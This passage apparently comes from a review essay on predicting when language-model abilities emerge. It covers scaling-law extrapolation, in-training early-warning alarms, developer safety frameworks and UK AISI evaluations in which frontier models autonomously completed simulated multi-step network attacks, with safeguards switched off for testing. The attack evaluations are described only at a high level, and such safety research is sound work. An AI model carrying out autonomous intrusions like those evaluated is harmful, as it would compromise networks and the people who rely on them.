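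Some researchers already report results in this form. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, trained networks to solve equations step by step and found that runs on the larger problem set either learned the task or collapsed. In one set of eight runs, six escaped the collapse and solved an average of 83 per cent of the equations. The score is informative, but eight runs leave the probability of escape very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 97 per cent.

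A single large run is even less informative. If it fails, the probability of success at that size could still be as high as 97.5 per cent by the same standard, and the run doesn't show how well a successful model would perform. If it succeeds, the probability could be as low as 2.5 per cent, and there is only one score from which to estimate how well other successful runs would perform. A developer who finds that one model lacks an ability therefore can't conclude that a second model of the same size, trained on the same data, would also lack it.

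## Predicting abilities of larger models from smaller ones

If every model in a family scores at chance on a task, a curve that stays flat fits the results as well as one that rises sharply at the next size. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) defines emergence prediction as the problem of using only models that fail at a task to predict the point in scaling at which later models will begin to succeed.

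Predicting a larger model's abilities is much easier once smaller models have some success. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI extrapolated from smaller models to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on coding problems. According to Snell and colleagues, the forecast spanned a 1,000-fold increase in compute. But the smaller models already had this ability to some degree, and the forecast did not predict when a model would acquire an ability that all the smaller ones lacked.

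### Finetuning moves the point of emergence

Snell and colleagues found that finetuning, which is extra training on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. More examples move the point of emergence further. They describe the score of a model with pretraining loss L by a bent line,

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. E depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

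E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

They fit all the constants jointly to the scores of many finetuned models. To predict when a model will succeed without finetuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

For the test, they fitted the formula to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model from the public OpenLLaMA family and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true point of emergence. The predicted loss at emergence was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. They then left out the later snapshots to see how early they could have made a successful prediction.

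| Benchmark | Task | Compute at emergence, relative to the best model used |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

With weaker models than these, the predictions missed, sometimes by a wide margin. Even on GSM8K, one attempt narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

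An error of 0.1 in the loss also corresponds to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By their conversion, going from the existing 70-billion-parameter model to one with 325 billion lowers the loss by about 0.15, so an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of nearly three. If the conversion is similar for OpenLLaMA, the permitted error is about as large as the lead time. Checking the APPS prediction would require training a larger model on the same data.

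They also compared several formulas for E(D) on the same four benchmarks, so some of the accuracy may come from choosing the formula that worked best there. They don't know why finetuning has this effect. It might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability the network already has. They suspect finetuning helps less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those of an autonomous agent.

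### Making the test easier

Instead of changing the model, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, change the test. They show the model part of a worked solution, either the beginning of it or the whole text with random words hidden. In a third method, they choose each token by combining the model's scores with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. The hint level H is zero for the original test. They fit

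accuracy = max(F, A₀ + (A₁ − A₀) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, σ is an S-shaped function from zero to one, and F, A₀ and A₁ set the floor and ceiling. Hint and scale add up inside σ, so one unit of H has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁. A small model with hints therefore gives information about the curve that larger models follow without them.

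The main test used Delphi, a family of models trained in the same way at twelve compute budgets. Those trained with up to 10²⁰ operations solved 0.5 to 2 per cent of GSM8K. From these models, the third method predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9 per cent. An ordinary curve fitted to the scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks.

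The ordinary curve is a weak baseline when all the data it is fitted to are close to zero. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to two small models predicted that the large model would score near 100 per cent on competition mathematics, but it scored 12 per cent. Still, a 1,000-fold extrapolation from models that score this close to zero is the strongest result of its kind so far.

Prediction accuracy also depends on repeated training runs. With the third method, the average error over nine sets of Delphi models was 3.3 points with up to three seeds per budget and 10.2 points with only one, as one might expect if chance determines whether a small model learns part of an ability.

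Hints help only models that can use them, and Delphi models below 10²² operations scored at most 12 per cent even when van Adrichem and colleagues showed them the entire solution, reworded to leave out the final answer. For long extrapolations on Delphi, hiding words gave forecasts that were too low and showing the beginning gave forecasts that were too high, so averaging the two did well partly because the errors cancelled. The main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

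### Why multiple-choice scores lose the trend

Another approach is to extrapolate the loss on the correct answer, which changes smoothly, and convert it into a score. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced where this conversion fails on multiple-choice tests, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the log-probability of the correct option, turned it into a probability, divided it by the total probability of all the options, and marked the question right if the correct option had the highest probability. At each stage, they measured how closely the score on each question correlated with training compute.

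On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was initially above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Dividing by the total reduced that share to 40 per cent, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further.

The division makes prediction harder because its result depends on the probabilities of the incorrect options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each incorrect option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one incorrect option, it answers incorrectly. Predicting the 0.4 perfectly is therefore not enough to predict whether the model answers correctly. In the actual models, the probability on incorrect options varied by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct one. The Brier score also depends on the incorrect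 options, so using it instead of accuracy didn't restore the trend.

The correlation measure itself causes part of the final drop. Even if the answers to a question follow a perfectly regular pattern, changing once from wrong to right as models grow, their correlation with compute exceeds 0.75 only if the change falls within roughly the middle half of the models. The larger drop, from 90 to 40 per cent, is between two continuous scores, so this effect doesn't explain it.

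These correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark average could be easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that shifts between wrong options do not cancel in the average, because a shift changes the grade only when one of those options is close to overtaking the correct one. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but they did not show that these trends can be extrapolated.

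### How often abilities follow the loss

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores on only 18 tasks (39 per cent) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly in a breakthrough. The breakthroughs fit an S-shaped curve better than a straight line, so the 39 per cent counts only tasks that fit one simple formula, and other methods may predict more.

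The type of curve also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one set of models and followed a clean trend in another, where the test had a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while another with a wider range of losses showed one. The text used to measure the loss mattered too. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, switching from web text to computer code reversed which of two training sets seemed to give better scores at the same loss.

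*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. It finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. This law has the same form as the exact-match formula, with compute in place of parameters. Fixing the ratio removes one source of irregularity, but fitting the law still requires models with measurable accuracy.

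*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) showed that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer differ. This result and the 39 per cent can both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. If a score first falls and then rises as the loss improves, two models with equal loss can still have equal scores. The correspondence lets a developer infer the abilities of a new model from an older one with the same loss, but not when the new model reaches a loss that no earlier model has reached. It also can't be exact near the point of emergence, where runs that differ only in their seed can succeed or fail at similar losses.

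Poorly tuned small models may account for some of the irregularity. In the 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for the loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. No law was visible with four combinations. One was visible but imprecise with 64, and it was accurate with 256.

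Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss this range 72 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 27 per cent for the larger one. Small models would tend to look worse than they are, making the curve too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic. Better tuning should make forecasts of the loss more reliable, but the experiment didn't test whether it makes abilities more predictable.

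### Combining many public models

Training a series of models for each forecast is expensive, so some researchers combine published scores for models from many developers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues (2024), who used the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. They reduced these scores to a few underlying capabilities, then used an S-shaped curve to predict each benchmark score from those capabilities. Model families can differ in how much capability they gain from the same compute, which helps explain why this method was more accurate than curves based on compute or parameter count alone.

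Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a single capability number for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks. The predicted score is

σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The formula accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, on average. Models also had specialities that a single number misses. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

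If every model scores zero on a benchmark, any sufficiently high estimate of its difficulty fits the data. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them. They forecast the capability of leading models by extending its past growth of 0.55 units per year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This method predicts general progress better than it predicts when a particular ability will appear.

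*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a more flexible approach, training a network to forecast a model's performance from its past accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. A low average error doesn't show that the network can predict a jump, because a method can achieve it by accurately predicting the many scores that change slowly.

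### After reinforcement learning

Developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change performance substantially without changing pretraining compute. Two models with equal pretraining loss could therefore end up with very different abilities.

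Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with small language models that play chess. They pretrained the models on human games, finetuned them on written-out sequences of possible moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the score followed

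score = f(pretraining loss) + g · log(C/C₀),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, and g depends mainly on the number of pretraining tokens. Models with lower pretraining loss almost always ended up with higher scores. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 after little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after much more. Pretraining loss was in fact a better guide to the score after extensive reinforcement learning than to the score before it.

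Shen and colleagues also found this pattern when they started reinforcement learning from 14 different points in the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics. So pretraining loss can still be informative if the data and the later training stay the same and the forecaster knows how much reinforcement learning will follow. Developers of competing models rarely meet these conditions.

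The fit used puzzles of intermediate difficulty because g became unreliable on easy puzzles, where scores were near their maximum, and the models rarely solved the hardest ones. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Testing only the pretrained model could therefore miss an ability that later training brings out, and the chess experiments did not include a forecast of when that would happen.

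### Fitted formulas and physical theory

None of these methods derives its formula from a physical theory. Their designers chose bent lines, S-shaped curves and power laws because these fit earlier data, or trained a neural network to find the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and warns that they may break down beyond the range of existing models.

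The hint method most closely resembles how physicists predict a magnet's transition. In its formula, accuracy is halfway between A₀ and A₁ when β₁C + β₂H + β₃ = 0. The hint H needed to reach this midpoint decreases linearly as C grows, and it reaches zero at the scale where a model reaches the midpoint without a hint, much as a magnet's inverse susceptibility reaches zero at the critical temperature.

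Mean-field theory explains why the magnet's line is straight, but Van Adrichem and colleagues have no such theory for hints, so they can't calculate how far the straight line should hold. They cite a related result by Jones (2021), who trained networks to play a board game on boards of different sizes. The curve of performance against compute kept its shape and only shifted as the board grew, much as curves for different system sizes line up in finite-size scaling.

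Nam and colleagues derive learning curves from their model of independent skills, but applying the model to GSM8K or MMLU would require a list of the underlying skills, which nobody has.

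## Predicting the moment of an ability within one training run

Forecasts based on smaller models estimate the size or loss at which an ability will appear. During a training run, developers can also measure changes inside the network, which might reveal that an ability is developing while its score is still flat. In networks that learn a parity function, for example, the weights drift steadily throughout the plateau. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a language model whose attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before its score on a grammar test improved. Suppressing this attention delayed the improvement. But the review notes that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective, because researchers chose what to measure after studying the finished network.

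### Progress measures for modular addition

The best-known example comes from grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, with 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. They then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number n by the waves cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. From the waves for a and b, it computes

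cos(w(a + b − c))

for every possible answer c. This is largest when c is correct. The network adds up the results for five values of w, so the scores of wrong answers largely cancel out.

Nanda and colleagues used these five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually as a mechanism forms. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. The excluded loss is the training loss when they are removed from the output, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

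| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, but test loss stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers, and test loss drops suddenly |

The mechanism formed over about 8,000 epochs in which the test loss hardly changed. But the measures did not predict the drop, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come.

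### The local learning coefficient

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how precisely the weights have to be set. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε. If the loss depends on a single weight w as w², the permitted range is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

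Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and used plateaus in the λ curve to divide the run into five stages. They could identify changes that matched four of the stages. For example, previous-token heads formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. They located the plateaus after training by smoothing the λ curve, so they used λ to detect the stages rather than forecast them.

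The theory behind λ does describe when a transition should occur. A learner that weighs all solutions by their probability given n examples favours the one with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ log n,

a trade-off much like the one between energy and entropy in the noisy perceptron. If a new solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the old one but a λ that is 10 higher, it takes over at about 9,100 examples. To calculate this in advance, one would need the loss and λ of a solution that the network has not yet found. Gradient descent also need not switch at the same point as this ideal learner.

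### When an alarm is a forecast

Several newer studies propose alarms that go off during training, before an ability arrives. The number of steps between the two is the alarm's lead time. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, takes one training step on each of two batches, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. The alarm goes off when this difference rises well above its early level. In three runs on a task about nested brackets, it went off at step 200 every time, while the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The lead time was over 90 per cent of the steps before generalisation in each run, but an alarm fixed at step 200 would have given the same lead times, so a long lead time alone is weak evidence that an alarm can predict when an ability will arrive.

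Xu also reports no false positives among six runs without weight decay. Xu's evidence is that none of these networks generalised, but the alarm could still have gone off in some of them.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes an alarm that compares the distances between classes in the network's internal representations with the spread within each class. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm went off an average of 950 steps before generalisation, with a standard deviation of 250. All eight networks generalised, so these runs cannot show how often the alarm would go off in networks that never do.

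### Thirty small transformers

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests an alarm's lead time, ordering of runs and false alarms together. It is a single-author preprint with no known independent replication. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before each test, though not with an independent registry.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and passages repeat at varying distances. The ability was copying from an earlier occurrence, which requires an induction head. Howe counted it as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 at two successive checks. A drop of 2 means the model gives the right token about seven times the probability. The precursor was the previous-token head that an induction head depends on. The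 alarm went off when the strongest such head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

The networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Their alarms went off a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 per cent of the run, with a range of 825 to 1,125 steps. The networks learned to copy in nearly the same order as their alarms had gone off (rank correlation 0.977).

For comparison, Howe chose the best threshold on the training loss with hindsight. It had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but a median lead of only 50 steps, and in the worst case the loss crossed it 25 steps after the ability had arrived. A rule that fires exactly when an ability arrives would order the runs perfectly but give no warning. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by correlation alone and acknowledges that this was a mistake.

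The alarm also has to improve on what developers can predict before training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) forecasts when induction heads form from the batch size and context length, and finds little variation between seeds. Howe's runs also varied only modestly, so guessing step 6,525 for every network would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The alarm narrowed the prediction to a 300-step window, from 825 to 1,125 steps after it went off. Howe set the window using 15 of the networks, and the other 15 all learned to copy within it.

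Howe then held the rule fixed and applied it to new networks. In the first blind test, which used a wider network and less repetition, the ability appeared within the window in all 10 runs. In the second, which used a new artificial language of the same type, it appeared within the window in 9 of 10.

### Runs in which the ability cannot form

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy, ten because their training text had no repetition and five because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition, but they didn't, because the current token alone determined the probabilities of the next one and earlier tokens were useful only for copying.

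Howe therefore altered the language so that the next token also depended on the token before the current one, which made previous-token heads useful in their own right. In ten networks that could not learn to copy, the simple alarm now went off 10 times out of 10, between steps 650 and 4,400. (Two earlier attempts at such a language had failed. One was impossible to learn, and the other was so rich that induction did not form in the available time.)

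The revised alarm, which Howe specified before the test, required two signals at the same check: a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying. Neither was reliable alone, since the copying signal also went off prematurely in two of the ten networks that later learned to copy. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In the altered language, it correctly ranked all ten successful runs by when they learned to copy, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. This is puzzling, because in the original language the early improvement in copying was unrelated to when the ability arrived (a rank correlation of −0.03).

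Across all the experiments, the appropriate alarm for each language did not go off in any of 33 blocked runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to about 11 per cent.

### Why the lead is proportional to the run

A fixed lead of 975 steps works only if training keeps its pace. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a median of 84 per cent of the time to the ability, with a range of 74 to 90 per cent. This gives the rule

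time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm.

Howe found this rule after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. In that test, which used a new learning rate, the predicted window ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and the ability arrived within it in all five runs. Five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent. The window is also much wider than the earlier one. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, which is nearly as wide as the whole range of arrival times in the original 30 networks.

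Nobody has explained the figure of 1.19. Howe hypothesizes that the things a network could learn compete for the gradient. The single-index model with information exponent 3 makes part of the pattern less surprising. In that model, the overlap takes 15.7 units of time to rise from 0.06 to 1, whatever its starting value. An alarm at 0.06 would therefore have the same lead for every seed, and a lower learning rate would lengthen the lead in proportion to the rest of the run. If the overlap started at 0.01, the alarm would come 84 per cent of the way through the time it takes to reach 1. But a different threshold would give a different percentage, so the model doesn't explain why Howe found similar figures with different languages and alarms.

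The ratio does not hold for other alarms. One of Golwala's networks, which learned to combine permutations, took 3.7 times as long to generalise as to trigger the alarm. In Xu's experiments, the alarm's lead time grew more than proportionally with the length of the run.

### Alarms that fail when the recipe changes

Howe had earlier developed the method on 466 grokking runs, including runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. Some runs used altered training recipes that changed the time to generalisation by a factor of up to about 100. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under the ordinary recipe, about 60 per cent of the delay, and raised no alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure.

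The alarm gave much less warning when Howe tested it on the altered recipes. It had learned to avoid false alarms by using the size of the weights as context, and the new recipes broke the usual link between weight size and generalisation. Tuning an alarm to avoid false alarms on one recipe can therefore make it miss the ability on another. A simpler measure of the network's features still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on other tasks.

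Knowing the mechanism helped here too. Howe combined the simpler measure with the range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown generalisation to be possible, and recovered 12,400 steps of warning. Thresholds fitted to one type of task did not work on the other. On the algorithmic tasks, no forecaster could keep false alarms below 5 per cent, because some blocked networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful ones did before generalising. Another measure, which needed no labels, mostly detected the change of recipe, although it at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning.

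### What such a forecast requires

Researchers first have to name the ability, because without a test for it they can't define an arrival time to predict or build blocked runs. They also need to know enough about its mechanism to choose a precursor. For induction heads, years of earlier research had already identified a precursor. The local learning coefficient avoids this requirement, but no one has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

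The forecaster also needs access to the network at short intervals during training. Howe found that previous-token heads came before copying in seven sets of public models from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. In OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion tokens, but copying first appeared at a checkpoint 20 billion tokens later. Checkpoints this far apart can confirm the order of events but can't test a forecast of the timing. The order was also measured on artificial sequences, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which follows attention heads in three models with about a billion parameters, leaves open whether the timing is the same on natural text.

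Finally, researchers need to calibrate the alarm on repeated runs, including blocked ones, and recalibrate it whenever a new recipe changes the pace of training. Howe was able to do 118 language-model runs because the networks were small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card.

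## Whether any of this forecasts dangerous capabilities

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, cost too much to train dozens of times, so their developers can't calibrate an alarm as Howe did. They would still like some warning of a dangerous ability. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) expressed this hope early, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They compared a model's overall performance to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather, which varies far more. In their experience at the AI company Anthropic, abrupt jumps occurred on a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They asked how often jumps happen, on which kinds of task, why, and whether they have leading indicators.

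Lubana and colleagues studied percolation with regulation in mind, because risk-based rules assume that someone can anticipate what a system will be able to do. They suggest finding the structure shared by several tasks that improve suddenly, building a test for it, and using the test to infer when a model in another training run will improve on those tasks.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

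Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks typically include capability thresholds, safeguards, conditions for pausing and rules about who decides, but not a physical theory of how abilities arise.

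Stelling and colleagues want each threshold to work as an if-then rule. If a measured indicator of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. This requires regular testing but not a forecast. It works only if a model can't go from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests, so they recommend a safety margin.

The median framework scored 18 per cent, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. These scores are based on companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. Some developers do forecast, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding score. But regulators can learn from a published threshold only how a company will respond to an ability, not when to expect it. This limitation matters more now that California requires large developers to publish a framework and the European Union accepts one as part of the evidence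 that a developer complies with its AI Act.

### A network attack in 32 steps

The right safety margin depends on how steeply the ability rises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published results on an ability that is dangerous in itself. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts.

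If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with probability p, and an attempt ends at its first failure, the chance of finishing is p³², the same effect as in exact-match scoring. The average number of completed steps is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

| Success per step | Attempts that finish | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18.3 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 24.9 |
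| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

On these assumptions, completed attempts rise from 3 to 6 in 10 when the success rate per step improves by about two percentage points. Detecting that difference by testing a single step in isolation would take about 900 trials of each model for a good chance of success. Ten attempts don't measure the completion rate precisely either. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 7 to 65 per cent for the first checkpoint and 26 to 88 per cent for the second, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance.

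Mythos Preview completed 69 per cent of the steps on average, but its success rate per step was higher, because it never reached most of the steps it missed. Someone who put 0.69 into the formula as the success rate per step would have predicted one success in about 140,000 attempts.

Even the correct formula fits the results imperfectly. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step, so it should have finished about two of its ten attempts. It finished none, which would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The seven unsuccessful attempts by Mythos Preview ended after about 18 steps on average, not much further than those of Opus 4.6. One explanation is that a few steps near the middle are much harder than the rest. If a single step is the obstacle, the completion rate is just the chance of getting past it, and the length of the chain hardly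 matters. A record of where each attempt stopped would show whether this explanation is right.

The success rate per step also depends on the token budget, because a model can try again after a failure. Suppose each try at a step succeeds 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The model then finishes 5 per cent of attempts with two tries per step, 42 per cent with three and 77 per cent with four. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects larger budgets to raise it further. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In a defended network, a failed try could end the attack, so retries would help less and the model would need a higher success rate on the first try.

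If an attacker needs control of the whole network, a score that counts only complete attempts measures the hazard correctly. The sharp rise is then real, even if the model improves smoothly at every step. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics explains the rise but doesn't make it less dangerous. It also suggests that partial progress could serve as a warning, since Opus 4.6 got halfway through the chain before any model had finished it. But an attacker may do damage with only partial control, and a person could help the model past a step where it gets stuck. The danger from people working with models may therefore grow earlier and more gradually than the number of complete autonomous attacks.

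### Trend estimates and the models that exceeded them

AISI also tracks progress on a larger set of separate cyber tasks. It measures each task by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the longest task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. By May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

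The February estimate did not depend on any single past model, since leaving out any one gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check does not test whether future models will follow the same curve. AISI describes the fitted exponential as "not a future prediction" and could not tell whether the two new models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The test set was also becoming too easy to be useful for answering that question. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

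A forecast is hard to check if it doesn't specify the token budget, because the choice of budget can matter as much as many months of progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Raising the budget from two to ten million tokens lengthened the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half the time, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's rate, that gain equals about ten months of progress.

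### A prediction that failed within the year

AISI next spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

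The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, so a high score on the easier simulation did not carry over to the harder one. Tests of single skills also gave little sign of the difference between the models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on individual network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100. On evading detection, they scored 51 and 52 per cent respectively. The comparison is loose because Irregular and AISI used different tasks, but small differences on short tasks can become large ones on a long attack.

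Zero Energy also lacked the most useful measure of progress, the number of steps completed. Evaluators can count steps in The Last Ones because it has a planned route. AISI planned no route for Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier simulations. Nobody could have listed the steps of these attacks beforehand and tested weaker models on each one.

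Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits of the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, cloud services or real users. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach first. This easier start may explain part of the surprise, although GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the task was still difficult.

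It may be easier to forecast how an ability spreads than when it first appears, because by then evaluators have a test for it. On The Last Ones, open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months, according to The Decoder. Adding seven months to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 gives April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* attributes a consistent forecast to AISI, that open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027. But AISI cautioned in July that past delays don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

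### From a small test to a large deployment

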